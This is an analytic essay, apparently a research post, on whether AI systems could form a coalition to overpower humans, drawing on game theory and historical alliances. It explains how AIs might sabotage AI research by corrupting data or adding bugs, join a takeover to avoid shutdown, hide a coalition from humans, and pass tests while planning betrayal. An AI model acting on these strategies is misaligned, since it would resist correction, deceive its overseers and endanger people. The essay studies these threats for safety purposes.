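Self-improvement could produce the largest shifts, but an AI might be reluctant to try it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one for the same reasons it threatens humans, even if the less capable one built it.

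Salib's example is an AI that developers trained to make paperclips, but that came to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a better successor with the same objective. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but to the first AI, it is a dangerous rival for metal. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each AI wants to do the bending itself. Salib thinks goals of this kind are likely, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself.

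Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to make a successor share their goals. Until that last step, an AI would do better to wait before improving itself. If he is right, the members of a coalition might have less to fear from each other's growth. However, they probably wouldn't all reach the last step at the same time. The first to reach it could improve quickly while its partners still didn't dare to, and they could then put little trust in its earlier promises.

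Human developers may keep building stronger models whatever the existing ones want, and Salib points out that developers are likely to stop running a model once they have a better one. This gives existing AIs a common interest in holding back AI research, and he suggests that several of them could work together to corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code. Such a coalition would have a much smaller commitment problem than one that planned to take over the world, because all its members benefit if no stronger model appears, and they have no spoils to divide.

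### Humans can't easily trust AIs either

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* finds the same problem between AIs and humanity, with humans as the declining side. AIs will probably become more capable as developers use more data and computing power, and they may gain some abilities suddenly or speed up their own improvement. Once they are much stronger, they may no longer have a reason to keep a bargain they made with humans. Humans may therefore want to attack early, and AIs that expect this may attack even earlier.

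The obvious compromises are hard to reach because they also shift power. An AI that lets humans install an off-switch is weaker in every later dispute, and humans who allow AIs limited self-improvement give up some of their own power.

A new AI coalition would also shift power, which would give humans who discovered it a reason to act against it immediately. In *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, Benson and Smith (2021) ask why new alliances between states so rarely provoke an attack of this kind. They argue that allies can offer the enemy concessions to offset its expected losses, as long as they also limit the alliance's power or how quickly it takes effect. AIs could similarly accept closer monitoring while slowly building their joint strength, although hiding the coalition would be simpler if they could manage it.

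Distrust within a coalition may even cause an attack on humans. Powell describes a country whose ruling faction goes to war because victory would help it stay in power, although a peaceful settlement would give the country more. In an AI version, humans offer a coalition 60 percent of everything, while war would give the coalition an even chance of getting everything. Whichever AI is in charge gets 80 percent of what the coalition has, and the others get the rest.

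If the leading AI has a 50 percent chance of staying in charge under the settlement, it can expect $0.6 \times (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.3$. If a victory would raise that chance to 90 percent, it can expect $0.5 \times (0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.37$ from war. So the leader chooses war, even though the coalition as a whole would do better to accept the settlement. The other AIs would promise the leader a larger share to prevent this, but it can't rely on them to keep that promise once it has lost its position.

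### A threatened AI may join anyway

Fear of betrayal won't stop an AI from joining if it expects humans to shut it down, because a partner can't take away anything it would have kept by staying out. In the earlier example, joining is worth 0.075 to AI 2, which is less than 0.1 but more than the zero it would get if it were shut down. Even if the coalition had only a 10 percent chance of winning, joining would be worth 0.015. This is a serious weakness in the idea that distrust will protect humans, because distrust has the least effect on the AIs with the strongest reason to rebel.

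AI 2 doesn't need to be certain of being shut down to join. If it stays out, it gets 0.1 only if humans keep it running, so it joins if it thinks the chance that they won't is more than one in four. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within a year or two could easily put the chance that high, and a promise from humans would have to be quite credible to change its mind. Salib notes an exception for an AI whose successor would be perfectly aligned with its own priorities, since it might gladly accept replacement.

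AIs with modest wants are also hard to deter from joining, because a share of 0.15 is already more than they need. They would worry only about a partner that might destroy them or leave them with nothing.

Distrust would keep an AI out of the coalition only if the AI wants a large share of the coalition's gains, expects to lose most of that share to betrayal, and has a reasonably safe alternative to joining. Humans have the most control over the last condition.

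### Could the partners make betrayal less likely?

AI 1 could give away some of its strength before the attack. Fearon observes that a rising state can gain from doing this if it prevents a war, and that European states that had won territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. In the earlier example, if AI 1 handed over enough hardware to reduce its chance of winning a later fight from 0.8 to 0.7, AI 2 could expect at least 0.25 of the spoils. Joining would then be worth 0.125 to AI 2, so it would join, and AI 1 would still keep up to three quarters of the spoils. But AI 2 could take the hardware and stay out of the attack, and the gift would achieve nothing if AI 1 could quickly replace what it gave away.

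Delay would help the coalition form if the AIs were becoming more equal. Suppose AI 1 and AI 2 would be equally strong in a year and remain so, and AI 2 could therefore expect half of the spoils. If there is a 2 percent chance each month that humans discover the plot or replace one of the AIs, a plan that waits a year is worth about 0.196 to AI 2. If the chance is 10 percent each month, the plan is worth only about 0.07, and AI 2 does better by staying out. Humans can therefore make waiting less attractive by inspecting or replacing AIs often, although frequent replacement also gives each AI less to lose.

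An AI might back its promise with a hostage, meaning something it values that its partner could destroy. AI 1 would gain 0.35 by leaving AI 2 with 0.15 instead of the promised half, so AI 1 would have to value the hostage at more than 0.35. Goldstein points out that countries have sometimes spared each other's cities because each could retaliate against the other's, but that AIs may have no civilians or cities to threaten. AI 1 could instead give AI 2 control of the hardware AI 1 runs on. This would give AI 2 little assurance if AI 1 had a hidden copy elsewhere, and if it didn't, AI 1 would have to worry about AI 2 betraying it.

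The partners could also divide the spoils in small steps. Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly. The stronger state keeps demanding a little more, and each time giving in is no worse for the weaker one than fighting. Two AIs could divide most data centres this way. They might still fight over the chip factory if owning it changed the odds by more than the earlier rule's limit of about 11 points. And the weaker AI would get only as much as it could have expected from a fight at the start, so dividing the spoils peacefully wouldn't ensure the equal shares the partners had promised each other.

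Mutual disarmament would deal with another of Powell's reasons for war, that guarding a peace uses up resources. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to start a war. Suppose two very patient AIs each had to spend 6 percent of their combined resources on defence forever, or 12 percent in total. If a war would destroy only 10 percent, at least one of them would prefer to fight. However, they could hardly disarm before defeating humans, and afterwards each would need a reliable way to check that the other wasn't secretly making copies or weapons.

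Humans could accidentally make some of these problems easier for the AIs. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, so that humans and AIs can make bargains that last. If the limit applied to every developer, it would also keep the AIs' relative strengths more stable, so they would have less reason to fear that a partner would outgrow them. That isn't a good reason to let AIs grow quickly, since humans would be the first to fall behind. But the limit would protect against a coalition mainly by keeping humans strong and their offers credible, not by making AIs distrust each other.

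## Could AIs make binding agreements where humans cannot?

In the earlier example, AI 2 stays out of the coalition because it can't rely on AI 1's promise of half the spoils. If AI 1 could make a promise it couldn't break, AI 2 would join. Binding agreements between AIs would therefore make a coalition against humans more likely.

### Building a joint successor

Two AIs could stop being rivals by building a single AI to replace them both. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they will miss some deals because each hides information. They can avoid some of this by merging, but a merged company has more trouble getting its managers and staff to act in its interest. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to pursue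 both their goals.

The simplest version of this third AI would maximise a weighted sum of the two goals,

$$U = wU_1 + (1-w)U_2$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ measure how well it satisfies each AI's goal, and $w$ is the weight on AI 1's goal.

Suppose the spoils consist of the solar system and some distant galaxies. AI 1 values the solar system at 0.6 and the galaxies at 0.4. AI 2 is more patient and values them at 0.2 and 0.8. The AIs are equally strong, and each could expect 0.45 from fighting the other. If they split everything in half, each gets 0.5. A successor AI that weighted their goals equally would use the solar system for AI 1's goal and the galaxies for AI 2's, so AI 1 would get 0.6 and AI 2 would get 0.8.

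Any $w$ between 0.25 and about 0.67 leads to the same division, so the AIs have little reason to argue over the weight. But if AI 1 could expect 0.75 from a fight and AI 2 only 0.15, AI 1 would reject the 0.6 it gets from that division. They would then have to set $w$ at exactly two thirds, where the successor is indifferent to which goal the galaxies serve, and agree separately on how to divide the galaxies. AI 1 would need at least 37.5 percent of them, and AI 2 would give up at most about 81 percent. The split within that range depends on how well each AI bargains.

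AI 1 and AI 2 could build the successor at a site that both monitor and hand over their resources to it in small steps. Once it controls everything and both AIs have shut down, neither is left to break the agreement. But AI 2 needs the successor to be in place before humans lose, because if victory makes AI 1 stronger, AI 1 will no longer have any reason to accept the weights it offered earlier for each AI's goals.

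AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, includes a more modest version. American and Chinese AIs design a new system called Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce a treaty, even if it later receives conflicting orders or someone tries to retrain it. The two sides have to agree only on the treaty's terms, not on a full set of goals.

A common objection is that current AIs have no explicit utility function to merge. A successor could avoid this problem by having both original networks score each plan and adding the scores. But the two sets of scores would have no common scale. If one AI's scores ran from 0 to 1,000 and the other's from 0 to 1, the first AI's scores would determine almost every choice. The AIs would have to agree on how to adjust the scores, and each would have a reason to exaggerate how much it cared.

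### Reading each other's code

AIs could also stay separate and check each other's code before relying on a promise. Suppose two AIs must choose simultaneously whether to keep a deal or break it. Each gets 2 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that AI gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does.

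*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one player submits it, the other gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can sustain any feasible outcome of a game, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Many divisions of the gains meet this condition, so the AIs would still have to agree on one. The programs also protect only against one player switching programs alone. If any two of three AIs can overpower the third, two of them could switch programs together and attack the other.

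Requiring an exact copy is very restrictive, since AIs from different companies would almost never run identical code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

When two FairBots play each other, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, so the outcome isn't obvious. Let $S$ be the statement that both cooperate.

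1. If there is a proof of $S$, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so $S$ is true.
2. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within the proof system itself, so the system proves "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that proves this about $S$ also proves $S$.

So there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and each cooperates when it finds that proof. This works even if they are written in different programming languages. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

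FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which before cooperating also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against the program that always cooperates. An AI that reasoned like this would not cooperate with humans who promised to treat it well whatever it did.

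*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) showed that FairBots also cooperate when their search is limited, provided the limit is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked results of this kind by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, but noted that running the search itself would be impractical.

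A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other may never stop. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. If the probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

### Can language models do the reading?

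Language models usually can't prove what a program will do, but they can often make a good guess. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84 percent of the time when nearly all the names were scrambled.

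Even an imperfect reader could help a coalition. In an earlier example, an AI needed to be more than 60 percent sure that its partners would give it the third they had promised. Suppose only one potential partner in five is honest, and a reader judges honest and dishonest partners correctly 88 percent of the time. A partner that passes the check is then about 65 percent likely to be honest, which is just above the 60 percent needed. However, nobody wrote the 239 strategies to fool a language model, and an AI planning a betrayal would presumably try to fool its reader.

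*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced programs with strategies written in plain English. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair of strategies and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money equally with the second or keep it all. Of nine strategies, the most successful shared only with players that would share with it, and the one that always kept everything came last.

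When two players would each share only if the other did, their strategies were equally consistent with both sharing and both refusing. Claude, the judge, chose sharing. Glass points out that this result came from the judge rather than the strategies. The players also could not depart from their written strategies, because Claude made every decision for them.

Models can use agreements well when someone else enforces them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games where selfish choices hurt the group. All six consistently defected when they played a game once with nothing in place to support cooperation. The most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate were binding contracts about payments and a trusted mediator that could make choices for players who let it. An AI coalition against humans would have to enforce its own agreements, without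 the humans who ran these games.

### Is the displayed program the one that runs?

An AI could show its partner one program and run another. It could also let the partner inspect it thoroughly while a hidden copy prepared an attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face signed messages to show who sent them, but a signature is not evidence of what the sender will do later.

Duclaux and colleagues studied the case where each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but acts differently. They proved that if players don't randomise, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, in which nobody can read anyone's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. In the team's experiments, cooperation generally increased as programs learned more about each other, so partial inspection could still help a coalition.

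Testing an AI's behaviour has the same weakness, because an AI that recognises a test can behave well in it and betray its partner later. Even access to the right network might not be enough, because a trained network consists of billions of numbers, and it is hard to tell from them whether the AI will keep an agreement.

Two AIs could avoid some of this by giving control of one important decision to a short program that both can understand. For example, they could keep their weapons in a shared store that opens only if both agree. This would work only if neither could secretly alter the hardware and neither had weapons elsewhere.

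### Thinking alike

Similar AIs might cooperate without inspecting each other. Barasz and colleagues quote an older argument that compares two rational players to good students who must reach the same answer to the same arithmetic problem. If each player expects the other to make the same choice, both should cooperate, because they prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality.

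Suppose an AI thinks its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability $p$, whichever choice that is. With the earlier payoffs, it expects a payoff of $2p$ from cooperating and $p + 3(1-p)$ from betraying, so it cooperates if $p$ is above 75 percent.

Dividing the spoils would require much more confidence. If two AIs keep the peace, each has half. If only one launches a surprise attack, it takes everything, and if both attack, each can expect 0.45. An AI then keeps the peace only if

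$$0.5p > 0.45p + (1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 95 percent.

Copies in nearly identical situations might be that confident, but AIs with different training probably wouldn't be. Two copies could also reach different decisions if one had become much stronger than the other. Many decision theorists also think an AI should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't cause its partner's choice, so by this standard it should betray its partner however similar the two are.

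If both AIs reason in this last way, their similarity makes things worse, because each can predict that the other will attack.

### Why bargaining can fail even if promises bind

Even if AIs could enforce any agreement, they would still have to reach one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that greater intelligence would not guarantee this, and that even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had been superintelligent, they could not have been certain of resolving the Cuban missile crisis peacefully.

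One problem is that AIs may have different ideas of fairness. In the example with the solar system and the galaxies, the division with the largest total gives 0.6 to AI 1 and 0.8 to AI 2. AI 1 could reasonably object that an equal result would be fairer. If it got a sixth of the galaxies as well as the solar system, both AIs would have about 0.67. Both divisions are much better than a fight, but each AI might refuse the other's proposal to avoid a reputation for being easy to exploit.

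They could look for a neutral method of choosing between the two, but each method would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the method too. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AIs are more likely to clash in this way if different developers train them separately, and compares this to differences between human cultures. In one experiment, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if another person rejects the offer, both get nothing. Western students' average offers were usually between 42 and 48 percent, while the averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent.

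AIs may also make rash commitments to get a better deal. Suppose two equally strong AIs are dividing resources, and a war would destroy half the resources and leave each AI with an expected 25% of the original total. If AI 1 irrevocably commits to fighting unless it gets 70%, AI 2 does better to accept 30% than to fight. But AI 2 can make the same commitment, and if both commit before learning of the other's commitment, they fight.

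If neither commits, they split everything equally. Committing gains an AI 0.2 if its partner hasn't committed, and leaves it 0.05 worse off than accepting 0.3 if its partner has. An AI should therefore commit unless it thinks there is more than an 80 percent chance that its partner has already done so. The ability to make binding promises can cause a war here because it also lets AIs make binding threats.

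Private information can also prevent worthwhile agreements. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, and either could turn out to value it more, no voluntary procedure without outside subsidies can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Each has a reason to misstate what the item is worth to them.

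Suppose AI 1 wants to buy a chip factory from AI 2, and each AI's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the procedure with the largest expected gains, they trade only if AI 1 values the factory at least 0.25 more than AI 2 does. They miss about 44 percent of worthwhile trades but lose only about 16 percent of the possible gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones. The AIs could solve this problem by inspecting each other's code, but an AI that revealed the lowest price it would accept could expect to get exactly that price.

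These failures protect humans only if they happen before the attack, but the AIs may find it easier to agree at that stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks human developers could settle such disputes more easily than their AIs could later, because the developers know less about which arrangement would favour them. For the same reason, AIs may agree fairly easily on a rule for dividing what they capture if they don't yet know what that will be or which of them will end up stronger.

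### Could humans take part?

Humans can't show an AI their source code, but they can make commitments through institutions. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions among the "programs" that other players can read. For example, a government could pass a law that gives an AI a fixed amount of computing power every year, as long as the AI keeps its side of a bargain. The AI would have to judge whether the law would still be in force after the next election.

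The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that humans could live comfortably among much more capable machines under shared laws, as retirees do in a foreign country. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs that can merge won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Humans could ask for their goals to have some weight in the merged AI, but they would need enough power to make the AIs agree. They would also need a way to check the merged AI's design, probably with help from AIs that might be parties to the deal.

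Dai also points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Dai sees this as a competitive disadvantage for safe AIs. But it means that a coalition couldn't use a merger to recruit an AI still reliably under human control.

AIs will probably be able to use some of these methods much earlier than others. Current models can already read short programs and use contracts that humans enforce, and copies may already have some reason to trust each other because they think alike. Reliably inspecting large networks would take major advances. Building a joint successor may become possible even later, since an AI that can't give a successor its own goals can't give it a mixture of two AIs' goals either. Salib expects AIs to be able to improve themselves before they can pass on their goals.

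The first AIs able to threaten humans together may therefore have to rely on promises they can't enforce, but that could change quickly. Better tools for understanding trained networks would help humans discover a plot, but would also help the plotting AIs trust each other if those AIs had access to the tools.

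## When have wartime alliances broken up?

No court can force a government to honour an alliance or to share conquered land as promised, yet governments have often gone to war together. Some of these alliances broke up during the war, some soon after victory and some much later.

### Leaving during the war

Russia entered the First World War on the side of Britain and France. In February 1917 it was still planning for victory, and agreed to give France a free hand in the Rhineland in exchange for Russian gains in Poland. But the Bolsheviks seized power in November, signed an armistice in December and made a separate peace with Germany in March 1918. Davis attributes Russia's exit to the revolution, which the long war had helped to bring about, rather than to a quarrel over the spoils. Germany had also helped the revolution by letting the Bolshevik leader, Lenin, cross its territory on his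 way home from exile.

Germany could then move dozens of divisions west for an offensive in spring 1918. It still lost the war that November, partly because the United States had joined its enemies in April 1917. A coalition can survive the defection of a very large member if it has enough others or is gaining new ones.

In 1943 Italy left the Axis, the losing side in the Second World War. After the Allies landed in Sicily in July, the king dismissed the dictator Benito Mussolini, and the new government secretly signed an armistice on 3 September. The Allies announced it five days later, and in October Italy declared war on Germany. But the Germans had expected Italy to change course. They quickly disarmed most of the Italian army and occupied most of the country, and the fighting there lasted until May 1945.

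Russia and Italy both left their alliances under new governments, after the war had gone badly for them. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) similarly found that changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy strongly predicted broken promises. An AI's equivalent of a new government might be retraining by its developer. But neither country left while it was winning, and the members of an AI coalition that was quickly defeating humans might have just as little reason to leave.

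### The Balkan League

In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro allied against the Ottoman Empire, which still ruled Macedonia and much of the surrounding region. Serbia and Bulgaria had agreed in March how to divide Macedonia. According to a summary quoted in Emerson Kent's *Map of the Balkan 1912*, Serbia would get everything north of the Šar mountains, and Bulgaria everything east of the Rhodope mountains and the river Struma. The land in between would become self-governing if possible. If not, a line across it would leave Skopje and Kumanovo to Serbia, and Veles, Bitola and Ohrid to Bulgaria. Serbia promised to claim nothing south of the line, but Bulgaria could still claim land north of it, and the Russian Tsar would settle any such dispute.

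Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece wanted incompatible things from the start. According to *The Macedonian Question in the 1911-12 Negotiations* (1996), Bulgaria favoured self-government for Macedonia because it planned to annex the region later, as it had annexed Eastern Rumelia in 1885. Serbia wanted to divide Macedonia. Dymarski (2014) describes deep distrust between Bulgaria and Serbia, and thinks that all three countries each intended to take as much of Macedonia as possible, whatever the treaties said. Greece and Bulgaria had not agreed on a border.

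The Balkan allies attacked the Ottomans together in October 1912 and won quickly, even though they had every reason to expect a quarrel over the spoils. Each apparently hoped to do well out of that quarrel. Their alliance is some evidence against the idea that AIs would refuse to join a coalition if they expected to quarrel over the spoils.

The war then undermined the agreement. Bulgaria sent most of its army towards Constantinople, while Serbian and Greek troops occupied most of Macedonia, including land that the treaty gave to Bulgaria. Austria-Hungary and other powers insisted on an independent Albania, so Serbia had to give up its conquests on the Adriatic coast. Serbia wanted more of Macedonia to make up for this loss, but Bulgaria still expected the share the treaty had promised it. The Tsar offered to arbitrate but had no army in Macedonia to enforce a ruling.

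Pollitecon's *Secret Protocol Between Greece And Serbia* records a separate deal in which the two countries promised to support each other's preferred borders, including those with Bulgaria, and reserved the right to propose mediation or arbitration if Bulgaria objected. The Balkan League made peace with the Ottomans on 30 May 1913. About a month later, Bulgaria attacked the Serbian and Greek forces in Macedonia, starting the Second Balkan War. Romania and the Ottomans then attacked Bulgaria, which soon lost and kept only a small part of Macedonia.

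Bulgaria had the largest army of the three allies, and the other two combined against it, much as the weaker AIs turn on the strongest in the model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin. Unlike those AIs, Bulgaria badly misjudged its chances, so it started a war and lost land it could have kept.

### Victors who stopped short of war

The countries that defeated Napoleon in 1814 nearly went to war with each other. When they met at the Congress of Vienna to settle Europe's borders, Tsar Alexander of Russia wanted almost all of Napoleon's Polish state. Prussia would lose Polish land under this plan, so it wanted all of Saxony, whose king had been slow to abandon Napoleon. Austria and Britain thought this would make Russia and Prussia too strong. On 3 January 1815, Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty with France, the country they had just defeated. Each promised 150,000 men if one of the three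 was attacked.

The two sides compromised within weeks. Prussia took part of Saxony and some land on the Rhine, and Russia took most of what it wanted in Poland. Land can be split in almost any proportion, so a compromise was easier to find than it would be for two AIs that both wanted the only advanced chip factory. When Napoleon returned from exile in March, he found a copy of the secret treaty and sent it to Tsar Alexander, but Alexander stayed in the coalition and the allies beat Napoleon again.

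Davis considers this coalition remarkably durable. Its members renewed their alliance in November 1815, admitted France in 1818, and cooperated in some form until the Crimean War in the 1850s. They also left France largely intact. Alexander wanted France to stay strong, partly because fear of it would keep Prussia and Austria working with him. This is a good example of an effect described in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*: a defeated country that is still dangerous can keep the peace among the winners.

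The Soviet Union and its Western allies fell out soon after they won the Second World War, but never fought each other openly. Davis thinks the decisive issue was Stalin's refusal to allow free elections in Eastern Europe, and doubts that the cause was simply a dispute over territory. The United States accepted large Soviet gains, and in February 1945 it agreed to more in Asia so that the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan. Nuclear weapons probably helped prevent a direct war by making it so destructive. But many people still died in the wars in Korea and Vietnam, which *The Politics of Military Coalitions* traces to rivalries that came out of the alliance's break-up.

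Davis concludes that allies with common values can stay together without a common enemy, and that serious breaks come from disagreements about how to organise the world. This is encouraging for NATO, whose future he was writing about, but AIs with very different goals would be more like the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Rivals who cooperated in China

In 1900 Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Japan, the United States, Italy and Austria-Hungary sent a joint force to China, where the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement supported by the imperial court, were besieging foreign diplomats in Beijing. The eight powers had many disputes with one another, and several wanted the same parts of China, but their troops took Beijing together in August.

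The task was short, and much of the reward was easy to share. The 1901 settlement required China to pay 450 million taels of silver over 39 years, which the powers divided by percentage. Territory was harder to agree on. Russia had occupied Manchuria during the crisis and was slow to leave, and in 1904 Japan attacked Russian forces there. The partnership had broken down by then, but it had lasted long enough to defeat China.

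### How often do allies keep their promises?

Statistical estimates of how reliable allies are in war vary widely. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reports that two studies from the 1980s found that allies honoured 27 and 23 percent of alliances. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) puts the figure at 74.5 percent from 1816 to the end of the Second World War.

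The studies differ mainly in what the researchers counted as a promise. The early studies measured whether states joined their allies' wars. But some treaties only require a country to stay neutral or consult its partner, and others cover only certain enemies. For example, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization obliged the United States to act only against communist aggression, so the United States had no duty under that treaty to defend Pakistan against India in 1971.

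Leeds and colleagues looked at what each treaty required once a war had triggered it. They counted a promise as kept if the ally fought alongside its partner, even if it had promised only neutrality, or if it stayed neutral as agreed. They counted it as broken if the ally fought against its partner, or stayed out after promising to fight.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) took a similar approach but extended the period to 2003. Storm reports that they found allies kept their promises 50 percent of the time across all alliances and about 41 percent of the time in defence alliances. The later period seems to account for much of the drop. Their data contain 59 cases before 1945 and 43 from then on, and Storm's percentages imply that allies kept their promises in about 36 of the earlier cases (61 percent) and 6 of the later ones (14 percent).

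Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate from updated data in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two hundred years. They also find that reliability was lower after the Second World War, particularly for alliances with many members, but the lower figure for those alliances comes from a small number of closely related cases. In the data that Storm examined, each treaty triggered by a war counts as a separate case, and one war can trigger several, so the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

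Some of the cases counted as broken promises are also debatable. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted an ally as taking part in a war only if it lost at least 100 soldiers in battle or sent at least 1,000 troops. An ally that supplied weapons or prevented an invasion by moving its navy would not have counted. When El Salvador and Honduras went to war in 1969, the United States had promised to defend both and could hardly have honoured both promises.

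Storm points out that war tests only some alliances. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, war tested 53 percent of the alliances active before 1945 and 19 percent of those active afterwards. An aggressor will probably avoid a country whose allies look reliable, so the alliances that do get tested may be less reliable than average. Their record is therefore a poor guide to an AI coalition, which would choose when to attack.

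The figures also measure only whether allies kept their promises about fighting. An AI couldn't use the 74.5 percent rate to estimate how likely its partners were to hand over its share of the spoils afterwards.

### How often do the winners fight each other?

*Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* finds that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815 (46 percent), at least two members later went to war with each other. The rate can be this high even if most members stay at peace with most of their partners, because a coalition can contain many pairs of members. A coalition of five, for example, contains ten pairs. If each pair had an independent 6 percent chance of fighting, the chance that at least one pair fought would also be about 46 percent.

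Davis thinks allies rarely fall out after victory. He examined five great-power coalitions from the defeat of Napoleon to 1945, and found clear evidence that a former partner became the main rival only in the Second World War coalition. His sample leaves out wars between smaller powers, such as those in the Balkans. His test is also strict, because he asks whether victory itself broke up the allies.

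Austria and Prussia defeated Denmark together in 1864. The next year they put Prussia in charge of Schleswig and Austria in charge of Holstein, the two main territories they had won. In 1866 they went to war with each other. Davis argues that they were really fighting over how to unify Germany, and that both had seen the division as a way to gain time. He may well be right, but an AI deciding whether to trust a partner would care about being attacked two years after a shared victory, whatever the reason.

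### What did the losers gain?

| Losing side | First war between the winners | What the losing side gained from their quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1814 | About 40 years later | A say in the peace settlement |
| Denmark, 1864 | Less than 2 years later | Nothing |
| China, 1900 | About 3½ years after the capture of Beijing | Little, and Manchuria became a battlefield |
| Ottoman Empire, 1913 | About a month after the peace | The city of Edirne |
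| Germany and Japan, 1945 | No open war between the Soviet Union and the West | Help with rebuilding from rivals who wanted them as allies |

Bulgaria had captured Edirne from the Ottomans in March 1913, but it left the area poorly defended when it turned on its partners. The Ottomans retook the city that July and kept it in the peace treaty. The second war reversed only a small part of their losses in the first, whose outcome 1914-1918-online's *Balkan Wars 1912-1913* (2014) describes as the Empire's elimination from most of Europe.

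France and the Ottoman Empire could benefit when the winners quarrelled because they still had governments and armies. West Germany and Japan had neither at first, but they had people and industries that the United States wanted on its side. Humans who had lost all their power to AIs would be in a worse position than any of these countries, unless at least one of the AIs still had a use for them.

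The historical record is fairly good evidence that allies with conflicting aims can cooperate until they win. It is weaker evidence that they will then fight immediately, since the gap between victory and fighting ranged from a month to decades. Disputes over the spoils, disagreements about political order and changes of government all contributed, and no single cause explains every case.

### The alliances that never formed

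All these cases and statistics include only alliances that formed, which is a serious gap. If two governments distrusted each other too much to plan a war together, they signed no treaty for researchers to count.

Suppose 100 groups of states consider attacking a common enemy. Members would keep their promises in 50 of the groups and betray each other in the rest. They predict correctly 80 percent of the time whether everyone in their group will keep their promises, and they form an alliance only if they expect this. Then 40 of the reliable groups and 10 of the treacherous ones form alliances. A historian would find that 80 percent of the alliances were reliable, although only half of the original groups were. The historian's data would also omit the 50 possible attacks that distrust prevented.

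## What happened to the partners in revolutionary coalitions?

After a victory, allied governments can return to running their own countries, but revolutionaries who overthrow a ruler have to share one state and usually one army. AIs that had defeated humans would similarly have to share one planet.

### The Bolsheviks and the Left Socialist Revolutionaries

When the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in late 1917, many workers and soldiers in the big cities supported them, but most Russians were peasants. Early in 1918 the Bolsheviks had organisations in only 3 to 4 percent of rural districts. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries (Left SRs), who had just split from the main peasant party, had the rural following the Bolsheviks lacked. Cinnella thinks the Bolsheviks would quickly have lost power without the Left SRs (*The Tragedy of the Russian Revolution*, 1997).

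The Left SRs distrusted Lenin and demanded a guarantee before joining his government. Under rules adopted in November, the government had to submit its laws to the central committee of the soviets (elected councils), and every minister had to answer to that committee once a week. The Left SR leader Boris Kamkov called this an "immense victory". But the government could take emergency measures against enemies of the revolution and explain them afterward. Three Left SRs became ministers in December, according to Siegelbaum's *Destruction of the Non-Bolshevik Left*.

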